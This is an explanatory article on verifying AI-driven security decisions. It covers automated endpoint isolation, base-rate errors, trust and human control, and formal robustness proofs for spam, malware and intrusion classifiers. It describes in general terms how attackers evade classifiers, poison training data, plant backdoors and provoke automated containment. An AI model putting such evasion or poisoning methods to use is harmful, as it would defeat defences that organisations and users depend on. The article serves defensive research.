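# Verifying AI that makes automated security decisions

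## What it means to verify an automated security decision

An automated security decision is a judgement about a threat, and any resulting action, that software makes without a person approving that particular decision. Examples include a spam filter discarding a message and a program locking an employee's account after a strange login. Older tools follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. A learned security system instead gets its behaviour from training on data, and such systems now block traffic, isolate machines, revoke access and change code. Some officials and researchers want to connect them across organisations, so that a finding in one place triggers a defence in another, but they say the systems must be verified first.

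In engineering, verifying something means showing that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For security decisions, it is often unclear what to verify and against which specification.

### One laptop, 128 seconds

In August 2026 Microsoft published the timeline of an attack on a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company. QNET has a small security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and responds to intrusions. Some time between 08:30 and 09:22 a user opened a malicious file. The file started mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that runs scripts, and mshta.exe fetched more code from an address the attacker controlled. That code ran at 09:23:20. Within the same second, two detectors in Microsoft's security product, Defender, raised alerts based on the computer's telemetry, the records of what a machine is doing. One detected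 suspicious commands and the other a pattern typical of real attacks. Defender combined the alerts, found no sign that the attacker had moved to other machines, and selected isolation as the response at 09:25:02. Isolation began at 09:25:16, and by 09:25:28 the computer's only remaining network connection was to Defender.

No analyst acted during those 128 seconds, and the system took 102 of them to reach its decision. The account comes from a vendor that chose to publish this success, and its suggestion that a human delay might have let the attacker steal credentials is speculation. But the timeline is exact enough to show five places where a check could go.

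An investigator could examine the models, which Microsoft's documentation lists as graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models. Checking a model means testing how it behaves over a range of inputs, for instance whether an attacker could change the verdict by renaming a file. The output is a single verdict, that this laptop was compromised on this morning, and it can be wrong even if the model is good or right even if the model is poor.

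The action needs its own check because a correct verdict can lead to a harmful remedy. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support page from the security company Red Canary, describes how a machine that Defender has isolated can lose the connection an administrator would use to release it. This can happen to a laptop that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN). Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines also cuts off all of those machines.

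Verifying a decision also involves identifying the system that acted. A command that disconnects a laptop is dangerous if an intruder can send it too, and another company that receives a warning from Defender needs some evidence of where the warning came from. A name is poor evidence because it can vary. Defender disables some cloud accounts through an application with a fixed identification number, but Microsoft says the application may appear as "Radius Aad Syncer" in older installations. Attestation provides stronger evidence by showing cryptographically which software is running on which hardware.

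The last thing to verify is the pipeline, which includes the telemetry that reaches the model, the data that trained it and the updates that change it. Even a sound model gives bad verdicts on forged records. Axelsson noted in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an attacker might teach self-learning detectors to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary.

### Verification and its neighbours

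NIST, the US standards agency, defines verification in its glossary as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled. It lists inspection, analysis, demonstration and test as the usual methods. For example, the specification for isolating a laptop might have three requirements: the connection to Defender stays open, every other connection closes, and the isolation ends after a fixed time unless an analyst extends it.

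Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case the specification describes. An engineer could prove that the laptop's filtering rules satisfy the first two clauses for every possible network packet, but that proof would not show whether the laptop was infected. It may not even guarantee that the laptop stays connected to Defender, because if the laptop uses a VPN, the rules can permit packets to Defender but close the tunnel that carries them.

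Testing means running the software on chosen inputs and observing what it does. The first test on such a laptop would expose that fault. A test runs on a real network rather than the engineer's model of one, which is all that a proof covers. But even a hundred successful tests don't show that the software will handle the next case correctly.

Validation checks that the specification captures what people need. NIST's *validation* entry describes it as confirming that a stakeholder's true needs and expectations are met. Software could satisfy all three clauses and still cut off the one laptop an engineer was using to run a factory at night. Proving that the software meets the clauses would not reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in the clauses themselves.

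An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, for example, that mshta.exe ran, it contacted a rare address, and a registry entry changed. Each of these statements can be true even if the system's verdict is false. Explanations help a person who has the time and the evidence to test them. *Accountable partial understanding*, a 2026 paper on what people can know about autonomous software, describes an operator who has neither. A defence agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools) shows the hurried operator a machine-written summary and an "approve" button, but not the evidence behind the summary or the other possible responses. The operator takes on the blame without being in a position to judge, which the paper calls "liability sinking".

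All of these checks, apart from proof, eventually need an oracle, a procedure for deciding whether a given output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect as a bottleneck for automated testing; where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to decide. For a repaired program, running the old exploit again is a fairly good oracle. The decision to isolate the laptop is harder to check. Microsoft observed no further malicious activity afterwards, but a healthy laptop with no network connection would have shown none either. At QNET, the contact with the attacker's address is separate evidence that the verdict was right. In general, acting on a verdict removes some of the evidence that would have shown whether it was right, which is one reason for the claim that attack gives a clearer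 success signal than defence.

### Why "malicious" has no complete specification

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) observes that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification. A sorting program can be specified in one line, but the specification for an attack detector would have to classify every possible sequence of events on a computer as an attack or not.

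The program at the centre of the QNET case carries Microsoft's signature. Security people call its abuse "living off the land" because the intruder uses tools already on the machine. An administrator repairing a laptop and an intruder exploring it may type the same command with different intentions. If they leave identical records, no rule based on those records can distinguish them. Adding context helps, such as who typed the command, when, and whether anyone had asked for a repair, but an intruder with an administrator's password will match much of that context too.

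Axelsson distinguishes two long-standing ways around the missing definition. Signature detection starts from a list of behaviour that someone has already judged to be bad, which is in effect a precise specification of past attacks. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect, so it can catch new attacks, but being unusual is not the same as being malicious, and plenty of legitimate work is unusual.

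Attackers also respond to whatever definition a defender adopts. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) assumes that attackers modify their samples to avoid detection, so a fall in a classifier's accuracy is something they intended. If a complete written definition of "malicious" leaked, attackers could use it as a list of things to avoid. Engineers can still specify narrower properties, such as that a verdict must not change when a file gains a few meaningless bytes. Those properties can be worth proving, but proving them falls well short of verifying a claim such as "this laptop is compromised".

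### Two calculations about error rates

Without a complete specification, the usual substitute is a measured error rate, and here a low number can mislead. Take an organisation with 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, a false positive being harmless activity judged malicious. On an average day it catches 9.9 of the 10 attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless events, which is about 1,000. If software blocks everything the detector flags, the share of correct blocks is

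9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

This calculation applies Bayes' theorem. Ignoring the rarity of attacks when reading such figures is the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson's paper showed how it applies to intrusion detection. His example had 1,000,000 audit records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

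The table keeps the 10 attacks and the 99% detection rate, and varies only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False blocks per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

The 0.1% false alarm rate in the worked example is, if anything, optimistic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most learned intrusion detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1%, and only rare exceptions reached 0.1%.

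Microsoft can still report that at least 99% of its containment actions hit a real attack, mostly because Defender acts on incidents rather than single events. Incidents are groups of alerts that Defender has already linked, and real attacks are much less rare among them. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks the 1,010 or so events that the first one flagged. It would flag 9.8 real attacks and about one harmless event, raising the share of correct blocks from 1% to roughly 91%. This calculation assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. Two detectors that read the same telemetry, or learned from the same data, may well both mistake the same harmless script for an attack.

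The 99% figure is also limited because it measures precision, the share of actions that were right, and not how many attacks Defender missed. It allows for one wrongful isolation in every hundred. Microsoft also combines expert classification with machine-learning outputs to sort hits into true and false, so the oracle used to evaluate Defender relies partly on machine learning, as Defender itself does.

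False positives also do more harm once software acts on them. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. The paper nonetheless advises against tuning the detector to remove them, because analysts can sift out false alarms, whereas a missed attack goes unnoticed. That is reasonable advice for a system that only raises alerts, but if every alert disconnects somebody's machine, the machine is already offline by the time an analyst identifies the false alarm.

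The second calculation shows how much testing it takes to demonstrate a low error rate. If a system has a constant error rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use this rule because a side effect that never appeared in a trial may still exist. After n patients without a case, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's error rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million independent trials with no errors. If one error occurs, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

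The organisation in the example sees the 3 million events needed to test for false positives in three days, but somebody has to establish that each verdict was right. At one minute per event, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years for one person. Testing for missed attacks would take far longer, because at ten real attacks a day, 3 million would take more than 800 years to arrive. Butler and Finelli reached similarly impractical figures for aircraft software. Demonstrating a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight would take over a million years on one machine, and 114 years on ten thousand.

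They assumed that the probability of failure per input stays constant, and they noted that the problem gets harder if it does not. In security, that probability changes. In a test from *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android malware, detectors trained only on 2013 samples performed far worse on samples from 2016 and later than on samples from 2014, although performance did not worsen steadily with every year. An adversary is more damaging than drift because the adversary chooses the input. A detector that misses only one file in a million offers little protection against someone who is looking for that file and can use it everywhere once they find it. An adversary can also look for inputs that trigger the defence. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes attackers who provoke automated containment so that the defence itself disables an organisation's access.

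### Trust, reliance and control

In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued from difficulties like these that trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted and that reliance is appropriate instead. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how the system performs it, and reliance as delegating a task while keeping some control over its execution, including the power to end it.

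Taddeo and colleagues argue that trust is justified only if the person delegating can assess the system's trustworthiness, which means predicting its behaviour from its past behaviour and measuring the risk if that prediction is wrong. With AI in security, they say, nobody can make the prediction properly. The possible disturbances to a system's input are too many to test, the system may go on learning, and its inner workings are hard to read. Attackers can also corrupt it in ways that leave no trace in its record. A backdoor, for instance, is a planted association that changes the system's behaviour only when a certain trigger appears. They cite a medical experiment in which adding 8% of erroneous data changed the dosages for half the patients by about 75%. Because a corrupted system can have a clean record, the record does not justify trust. They criticise standards and certificates meant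 to win users' trust, but they do not conclude that organisations should stop delegating.

Taddeo and colleagues set out three requirements in place of trust. Suppliers should develop their models in house and look after the training data themselves. They should train the models against simulated attacks. They should also constantly compare each system with a clone, a copy that runs in controlled conditions and undergoes regular mock attacks, with an alert whenever the two diverge. The clone is the most original of these proposals, but it can miss a backdoor that was there before the copy was made, because both systems will carry it and agree until the trigger arrives. The first requirement is supposed to prevent that, so the third depends heavily on it. Taddeo and colleagues accept that meeting all three requirements may cost too much for ordinary commercial products, and insist on the full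 set only for national security and defence.

Other philosophers distinguish trust from reliance differently. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) recounts Annette Baier's view that trust is reliance on another's good will, and Russell Hardin's that it requires a belief that the trusted person's interests include one's own. On these views, software is the wrong kind of thing to trust, however well it performs. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sets out that objection but still uses the word "trust" in a broader sense, close to its everyday one. Accounts of trust also differ on monitoring. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that philosophers often link trust with not monitoring, while an influential theory by Mayer and colleagues separates the two.

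Much of this is about words, but it matters for verification whether better evidence could change the conclusion. It could not if software can never be a proper object of trust. Taddeo and colleagues, however, make a claim about the state of the evidence, and showing how a system will behave under attack would weaken that claim.

### When action is faster than review

Reliance in this sense requires control over execution, but execution at QNET took twelve seconds, so it is unclear how much control anyone had.

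It is less clear than vendors suggest how often defenders face attacks that fast. CrowdStrike (2026), another security vendor, put the average breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine, at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest at 27 seconds. An alert analyst could respond within 29 minutes, but nobody could review a decision in 27 seconds, and Defender's 128 seconds would also have been too slow. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, found that the median time between a first break-in and the hand-over of access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Yet the median time that intruders went undetected rose to 14 days. Many intrusions leave plenty of time for a person to think once somebody has noticed them.

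For fast decisions, recent proposals move the human decision earlier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes an "action envelope", a class of actions that an accountable person authorises in advance, with limits, and that the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. Software acts immediately inside the envelope, and people audit its actions afterwards. Actions outside the envelope need approval or are unavailable to the software. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows from self-driving car regulation the idea of a defined domain in which autonomy is permitted. It would allow autonomous defence only where actions are bounded, interruptible, recoverable and possible to reconstruct from evidence. The paper illustrates the scheme on two failure modes but does not test it in a working SOC. A trial of self-healing software by the Dutch research organisation TNO did not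 study trust directly, but *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) reports from experience that a supervisor must be able to switch off disruptive measures instantly.

A switch of that kind will rarely stop a twelve-second isolation, but it stops the next one. The argument of Taddeo and colleagues therefore still holds if control means that a person controls the policy beforehand and the recovery afterwards. For the seconds in between, the person has delegated without control, which Taddeo and colleagues call trust. They also required that control remain feasible in the time available, and for a single fast action it may not be. Whether those seconds are acceptable depends on how much damage can occur before a person can intervene.

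That in turn depends on whether recovery works. At 1,000 false blocks a day and ten minutes to review and release each machine, recovery would occupy about 20 people on full shifts. If a faulty update causes the errors, many machines will be blocked at once, a correlated failure (one in which many systems fail together because they share a cause). A laptop that has lost its connection to the console will also stay isolated, whatever the policy permits. Limits and rollback therefore do not remove the need for verification, but they shift it to requirements that are somewhat easier to check. Nobody can fully specify what makes a laptop compromised, but an engineer can specify that an isolated laptop must remain reachable, that isolation must lapse after a set time, and that software may isolate no more than a certain number of machines in an hour. The engineer can check all three before the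 system is allowed to act.

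## Proving properties of classifiers that detect spam, malware and intrusions

Many automated security decisions start with a classifier, a program that takes measurements of a file, an account or a network connection and returns a label such as "malicious" or "harmless". Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so an attacker who can push the score below the threshold can evade detection. In 2019, security researchers bypassed a commercial antivirus product that relied on a learned model.

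Because "malicious" has no complete definition, researchers prove narrower properties of classifiers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes robustness as the most studied of these, meaning that a small change to an input does not change the output.

Local robustness means that every input within a distance ε of a known input x gets the same label as x. Developers check this for each item in a test set and report the share that pass. Global robustness concerns all inputs, including files that nobody has written yet. It is particularly important in security because malware changes over time and becomes less like any existing test set, and because an attacker can search for a starting file at which the local property fails.

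A workable global property has to restrict which changes count or limit how far the score may move. It can't apply the local definition to every x, because any classifier that uses both labels has a boundary between them, and if its measurements vary continuously, two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close.

### Five properties and what they cost an attacker

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, did both for three detectors. One looks for cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Another looks for Twitter accounts that send spam, and the third looks for spam links on Twitter.

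The researchers first divided features into low-cost and high-cost. A low-cost feature is a measurement that an attacker can change without much time, effort or money, such as the number of tweets an account sends. All other features are high-cost. To find out what some features cost, the researchers collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts from an underground forum. Prices rose with the number of followers. Accounts with names of up to four characters sold for $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those with longer names.

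In the definitions below, F(x) is the score for input x, and the classifier labels x malicious if F(x) ≥ 0. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−F)), turns a score into a confidence between 0 and 1.

**Monotonicity.** A classifier F is monotonically increasing in feature j if F(x) ≤ F(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in j and x has the lower value. Raising the feature can then never make the input look less suspicious. Chen and colleagues required this of all seven cryptojacking features, including the number of web workers that a page starts. This requirement blocks attacks that disguise malicious content by adding harmless content. The attacker has to remove suspicious content instead, which may break the attack. For the number of followers, Chen and colleagues reversed the direction, so that gaining followers can never raise the score. An attacker can still exploit this feature, but only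 by buying followers.

**Stability** means that if x and x′ differ only in feature j, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c for a fixed constant c, however large the difference in j. This suits features that an attacker can set to any value.

Under the high-confidence property, if the confidence at x is at least 0.98, changing low-cost features cannot switch the verdict to harmless. For the two Twitter detectors, the property covers changes to only one low-cost feature at a time.

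**Redundancy.** The low-cost features are divided into groups, and an attacker must change at least one feature in every group to overturn a high-confidence verdict. The spam-account detector has four groups: the lengths of the name and profile, the number of tweets, the links, and the mentions of other users. The property must hold for every pair of groups, so changing only the links, for example, cannot overturn such a verdict.

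Under the **small neighbourhood** property, the score changes by at most c·ε if no feature changes by more than ε times its standard deviation. This property comes closest to the robustness studied in image classifiers, except that each feature has its own unit.

The value of such a property depends on its constants. For spam accounts, Chen and colleagues set the stability constant to 8. A confidence of 0.98 corresponds to a score of ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. Subtracting 8 leaves −4.1, which corresponds to a confidence below 2%. A single cheap change could therefore move an account from almost certainly spam to almost certainly legitimate without violating stability. The spam-account model they trained for stability alone failed the high-confidence property.

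### Training until no counterexample remains

Chen and colleagues used a classifier made of rules rather than a neural network. Each rule adds a number to the score when its conditions are met. In their illustration, one rule adds −1.99 if a page does not use WebAssembly (a format for running fast code in a browser) and has fewer than 1.5 web workers. Any set of decision trees can be written as rules like these.

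The rules depend only on which of finitely many thresholds an input falls below, so a verifier can represent every possible input with a finite set of yes-or-no variables. Chen and colleagues use one set for the original input x and another for the changed input x′. They add constraints that relate x to x′ as the property describes and a constraint that the property fails, then give the problem to an integer linear programming solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy the constraints, those values are a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the property. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds for every input.

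Training alternates between this verifier and a learning step. In the illustration, the first classifier gave a page with WebAssembly and one web worker a higher score than the same page with three workers, which breaks monotonicity. The first page triggered a rule worth R₁ and the second a rule worth R₂. The trainer added the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂ and made another pass through the training data to seek the most accurate classifier that obeyed it. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a model, needs a smooth function, so the trainer replaced the sharp thresholds with smooth curves for this step. It then restored the thresholds and reran the verifier, which found no counterexample.

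A real detector usually needs many such rounds, and the constraints accumulate. When the classifier passes, the program adds another decision tree to improve accuracy and repeats the loop, up to four trees for cryptojacking and ten for the Twitter detectors. The procedure always stops, but it can fail if the constraints contradict one another. That did not happen in the reported experiments.

An older approach is to train a model against simulated attacks in the hope that it will also resist others. Chen and colleagues trained neural networks this way on local versions of the same properties, then attacked them. They found violations of the global properties in most of these networks, including all of those for spam links. Where the attack failed, they recorded the property as unknown because a stronger attack might succeed, whereas the solver's answer does not depend on the strength of an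 attack.

### The price in accuracy

The cryptojacking data contained 4,000 web pages with seven features each, the spam-account data had 40,000 accounts with 15 features each, and the spam-link data had 422,672 links with 25 features each. The table compares the verified models with ordinary XGBoost models, a widely used kind of decision-tree ensemble. The true positive rate is the share of malicious items that a detector catches.

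| Detector | Verified property | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | None (XGBoost) | 100% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Cryptojacking | Four together | 100% | 3.2% | 98.4% |
| Spam accounts | None (XGBoost) | 87.0% | 2.3% | 92.2% |
| Spam accounts | Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% | 89.8% |
| Spam accounts | High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% | 91.6% |
| Spam accounts | All five together | 81.6% | 2.4% | 89.4% |
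| Spam links | None (XGBoost) | 99.0% | 1.5% | 98.7% |
| Spam links | Monotonicity | 96.3% | 3.5% | 96.4% |
| Spam links | Stability | 92.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% |
| Spam links | High confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% | 95.9% |
| Spam links | Small neighbourhood | 97.1% | 2.8% | 97.1% |

Chen and colleagues call the loss modest. That seems fair for spam accounts, where five guarantees lowered the detection rate by 5.4 percentage points and added almost no false alarms. The cryptojacking result looks worse when base rates are considered. If one page in 1,000 mines cryptocurrency, about a quarter of the pages the detector blocks actually mine it at the baseline false positive rate of 0.3%, but only about 3% do at a rate of 3.2%. The baseline figure is rough, since the test set held about 600 harmless pages and 0.3% amounts to two mistakes. For spam links, the high-confidence property more than tripled the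 false positive rate, and they report no detector with all the properties at once.

When every feature that an attacker can easily change was discarded, a spam-link detector caught only 79.9% of spam links, compared with 97.6% for the verified high-confidence model. These features are useful evidence as long as attackers leave them alone, and the property lets the classifier use them without letting them determine its verdict in the clearest cases.

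Training also takes longer. The median time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for an ordinary model. Training time matters for a detector that has to be retrained as attacks change.

The cryptojacking model with four properties also has a flaw that no proof would reveal: it satisfies the high-confidence property only because that property never applies to any page. The model's stability constant is 0.1 for each of seven features, so the scores of any two pages can differ by at most 0.7. Some pages score below zero, since the model clears most harmless ones, so no page can score above 0.7, which is a confidence of about 67%. The property covers only pages above 98%. An ordinary monotonic XGBoost model passed the same check because its trees never used the one low-cost feature. Someone has to read the specification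 alongside the model to notice either of these reasons, which is a job for validation.

### Verifying a neural network

The rule-based detectors are small. Ten trees of depth five have at most 320 rules in total. A neural network has no such short list of cases. Its layers compute weighted sums and pass each sum through a nonlinear function, very often the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

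*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the general verification problem as showing that a network Φ maps every input in a set X to an output outside a set S of unsafe outputs. Because X usually contains infinitely many inputs, a verifier cannot test them one at a time. Instead, it works layer by layer, computing bounds guaranteed to contain every output the layer can produce from inputs in X. If the final bounds do not overlap S, the property holds.

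Take a tiny network with one input that computes a suspicion score

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.1).

Suppose that an attacker can set x anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and that the file counts as malicious if the score is above zero. Over this range both units receive positive numbers, so f(x) = x − (x − 0.1) = 0.1, and the attacker can't escape. The simplest verifier tracks an interval for each quantity:

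- relu(x) lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
- relu(x − 0.1) lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
- f(x) therefore lies between 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the property because they allow a negative score. A score of −0.3 would require x to be 0.2 in the first term and 0.6 in the second. The bounds include this impossible case because the intervals don't record that both terms contain the same x.

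Splitting the range into pieces gives tighter bounds. On a piece that runs from a to a + w, the first term is at least a and the second is at most a + w − 0.1, so f(x) ≥ 0.1 − w. Five pieces of width 0.08 give f(x) ≥ 0.02 on each piece, which proves the property for the whole range. This method is called branch and bound. A verifier computes bounds, splits wherever they are too loose, and continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time. With one input this takes little computation, but cutting each of ten inputs into five pieces makes almost ten million boxes.

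It is often better to keep x in the calculation. A unit whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged, so the verifier can write the two terms as x and x − 0.1, subtract them, and get exactly 0.1 without any splitting. Verifiers can use zonotopes to do this for whole layers. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre plus a set of directions, where a point may move along each direction by any amount between −1 and 1. Here x becomes 0.4 + 0.2e, where e lies between −1 and 1, and x − 0.1 becomes 0.3 + 0.2e, so the shared e cancels when the verifier subtracts them.

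A unit whose input may be positive or negative is harder, because its graph has a corner. Let x now run from 0 to 0.4, so that z = x − 0.1 runs from −0.1 to 0.3. A linear relaxation encloses the bent graph between two straight lines. The upper line joins its end points and has the equation 0.75(z + 0.1), which is 0.75x. The lower line can be z itself, which is x − 0.1. Then

f(x) ≥ x − 0.75x = 0.25x ≥ 0, and f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.1) = 0.1.

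The true range of f here is 0 to 0.1, so the relaxation is exact, while intervals would give −0.3 to 0.4. In larger networks, the gap between the lines and the graph adds some error at every such unit, and the errors build up over many layers.

When approximation errors build up too far, the verifier can split on a unit instead of an input, treating z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases. The unit is exactly linear in each case, but n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of such networks is NP-hard. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and no known algorithm does so in polynomial time in the worst case. In practice, good bounds rule out most combinations early. For large networks, researchers often settle for a verifier that is sound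 but incomplete, meaning that it sometimes returns "unknown" but should never return a false proof.

### Why files and network flows are not like images

Much of the work on verifying classifiers was developed for images, where the standard property is that the classification stays the same when every pixel changes by a small amount, such as one brightness level out of 255. This is reasonable for camera images because such small changes don't alter what the picture shows.

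*Case Study* (2024) verified neural networks that identify malware and sort it into families, using both tables of features and images. Malware images typically show a file's bytes as grey pixels, but the size of a change in the pixels doesn't show whether the program still works. Changing every pixel slightly changes every byte slightly, which would almost certainly stop the program from running. Yet an attacker can often append a megabyte of unused data, an enormous change by any pixel measure, without affecting what the program does.

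The features of a network flow, the summary of one connection, depend on one another. For example, the total number of bytes equals the number of packets times their average size. If the verifier lets each feature vary separately, it will include flows that no computer could send. A proof over that larger set is still valid for the real flows inside it, but a counterexample may be a flow that can't exist. The proof also does not cover large changes that are easy to make, such as waiting ten minutes between packets.

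*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) deals with part of this by considering only the features that an attacker controls. Randomized smoothing runs a detector on many noisy copies of a flow and takes the majority label. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change smaller than a certain radius could overturn it. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because it is based on a sample of noisy copies. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works even for a detector built on a language model.

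The certified radii were 0.05 and 0.15, measured as a straight-line distance over all the controllable features together. An attacker who moves each of those features by only 0.05 can reach a total distance of 0.19 to 0.26, because small moves in many directions add up, so the certificates do not fully cover even that attacker. Chen and colleagues defined most of their properties by what a change costs rather than by distance.

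### Detectors and competitions in 2026

The best recent certificates for intrusion detectors are for models built from decision trees. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic. For each attack flow, an exact solver searched for any change of up to ε in each feature that would make the detector miss the attack. With ε = 0.2, the solver certified that no such change existed for at least 99.8% of flows for a random forest and 100.0% for XGBoost. With ε = 0.5, it certified at least 98.8% and 99.3%. A search attack that barely affected the trees reduced a convolutional neural network's detection rate to between 7.1% and 31.5%, depending on the random seed.

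For neural networks, the yearly competition VNN-COMP shows most clearly what verifiers can do. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare thirteen tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

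The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the judges recorded no wrong answers from it.

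| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Tasks settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Malware classification (MalBeWare) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
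| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters, the values a network learns in training, is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the competition, but it had only 18 tasks, some of which let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their tasks. They use attention, the mechanism behind modern language models. Attention multiplies uncertain quantities together and is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

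The malware networks were easy by comparison. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, settled 149 of the 150 tasks. The property was false in 29 of them. Ladner and colleagues had no description of this benchmark to publish, so readers can't tell from the results which changes to a malicious file the proofs cover.

Time limits are a larger obstacle for networks trained to be both accurate and robust. While preparing one benchmark, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. The certified networks also performed poorly. One labelled 57.19% of its test images correctly, and the verifier could certify only 35.49% under changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, rates too low for a useful security product.

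Most of Chen and colleagues' properties involve two runs of the same network, which the competition's standard format could not express until its 2026 version. The new tasks included 50 monotonicity properties for aircraft networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that their ordinary models seldom had a global property by accident.

Verifiers are software and have bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the judges counted as wrong, and the winner gave one. Some benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. One translates logic puzzles with known answers into networks. Another, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks rarely find them. According to the report, every SoundnessBench task that year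 had a counterexample, so any tool that reported a proof probably had a bug.

Other benchmarks offer less protection. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner, although it finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Under the rules, a reported proof stands unless some tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed most of the tasks with known counterexamples. ACT may have found a better method or may have a fault, and we can't tell which from the scores. One remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal, would be to make each tool output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

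Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every step. Near a decision boundary, the deployed network can therefore classify an input differently from the exact version that was verified, and two computers running the same network can also produce different results. A verified detector should run on software whose rounding the proof takes into account.

### How far this is from language models

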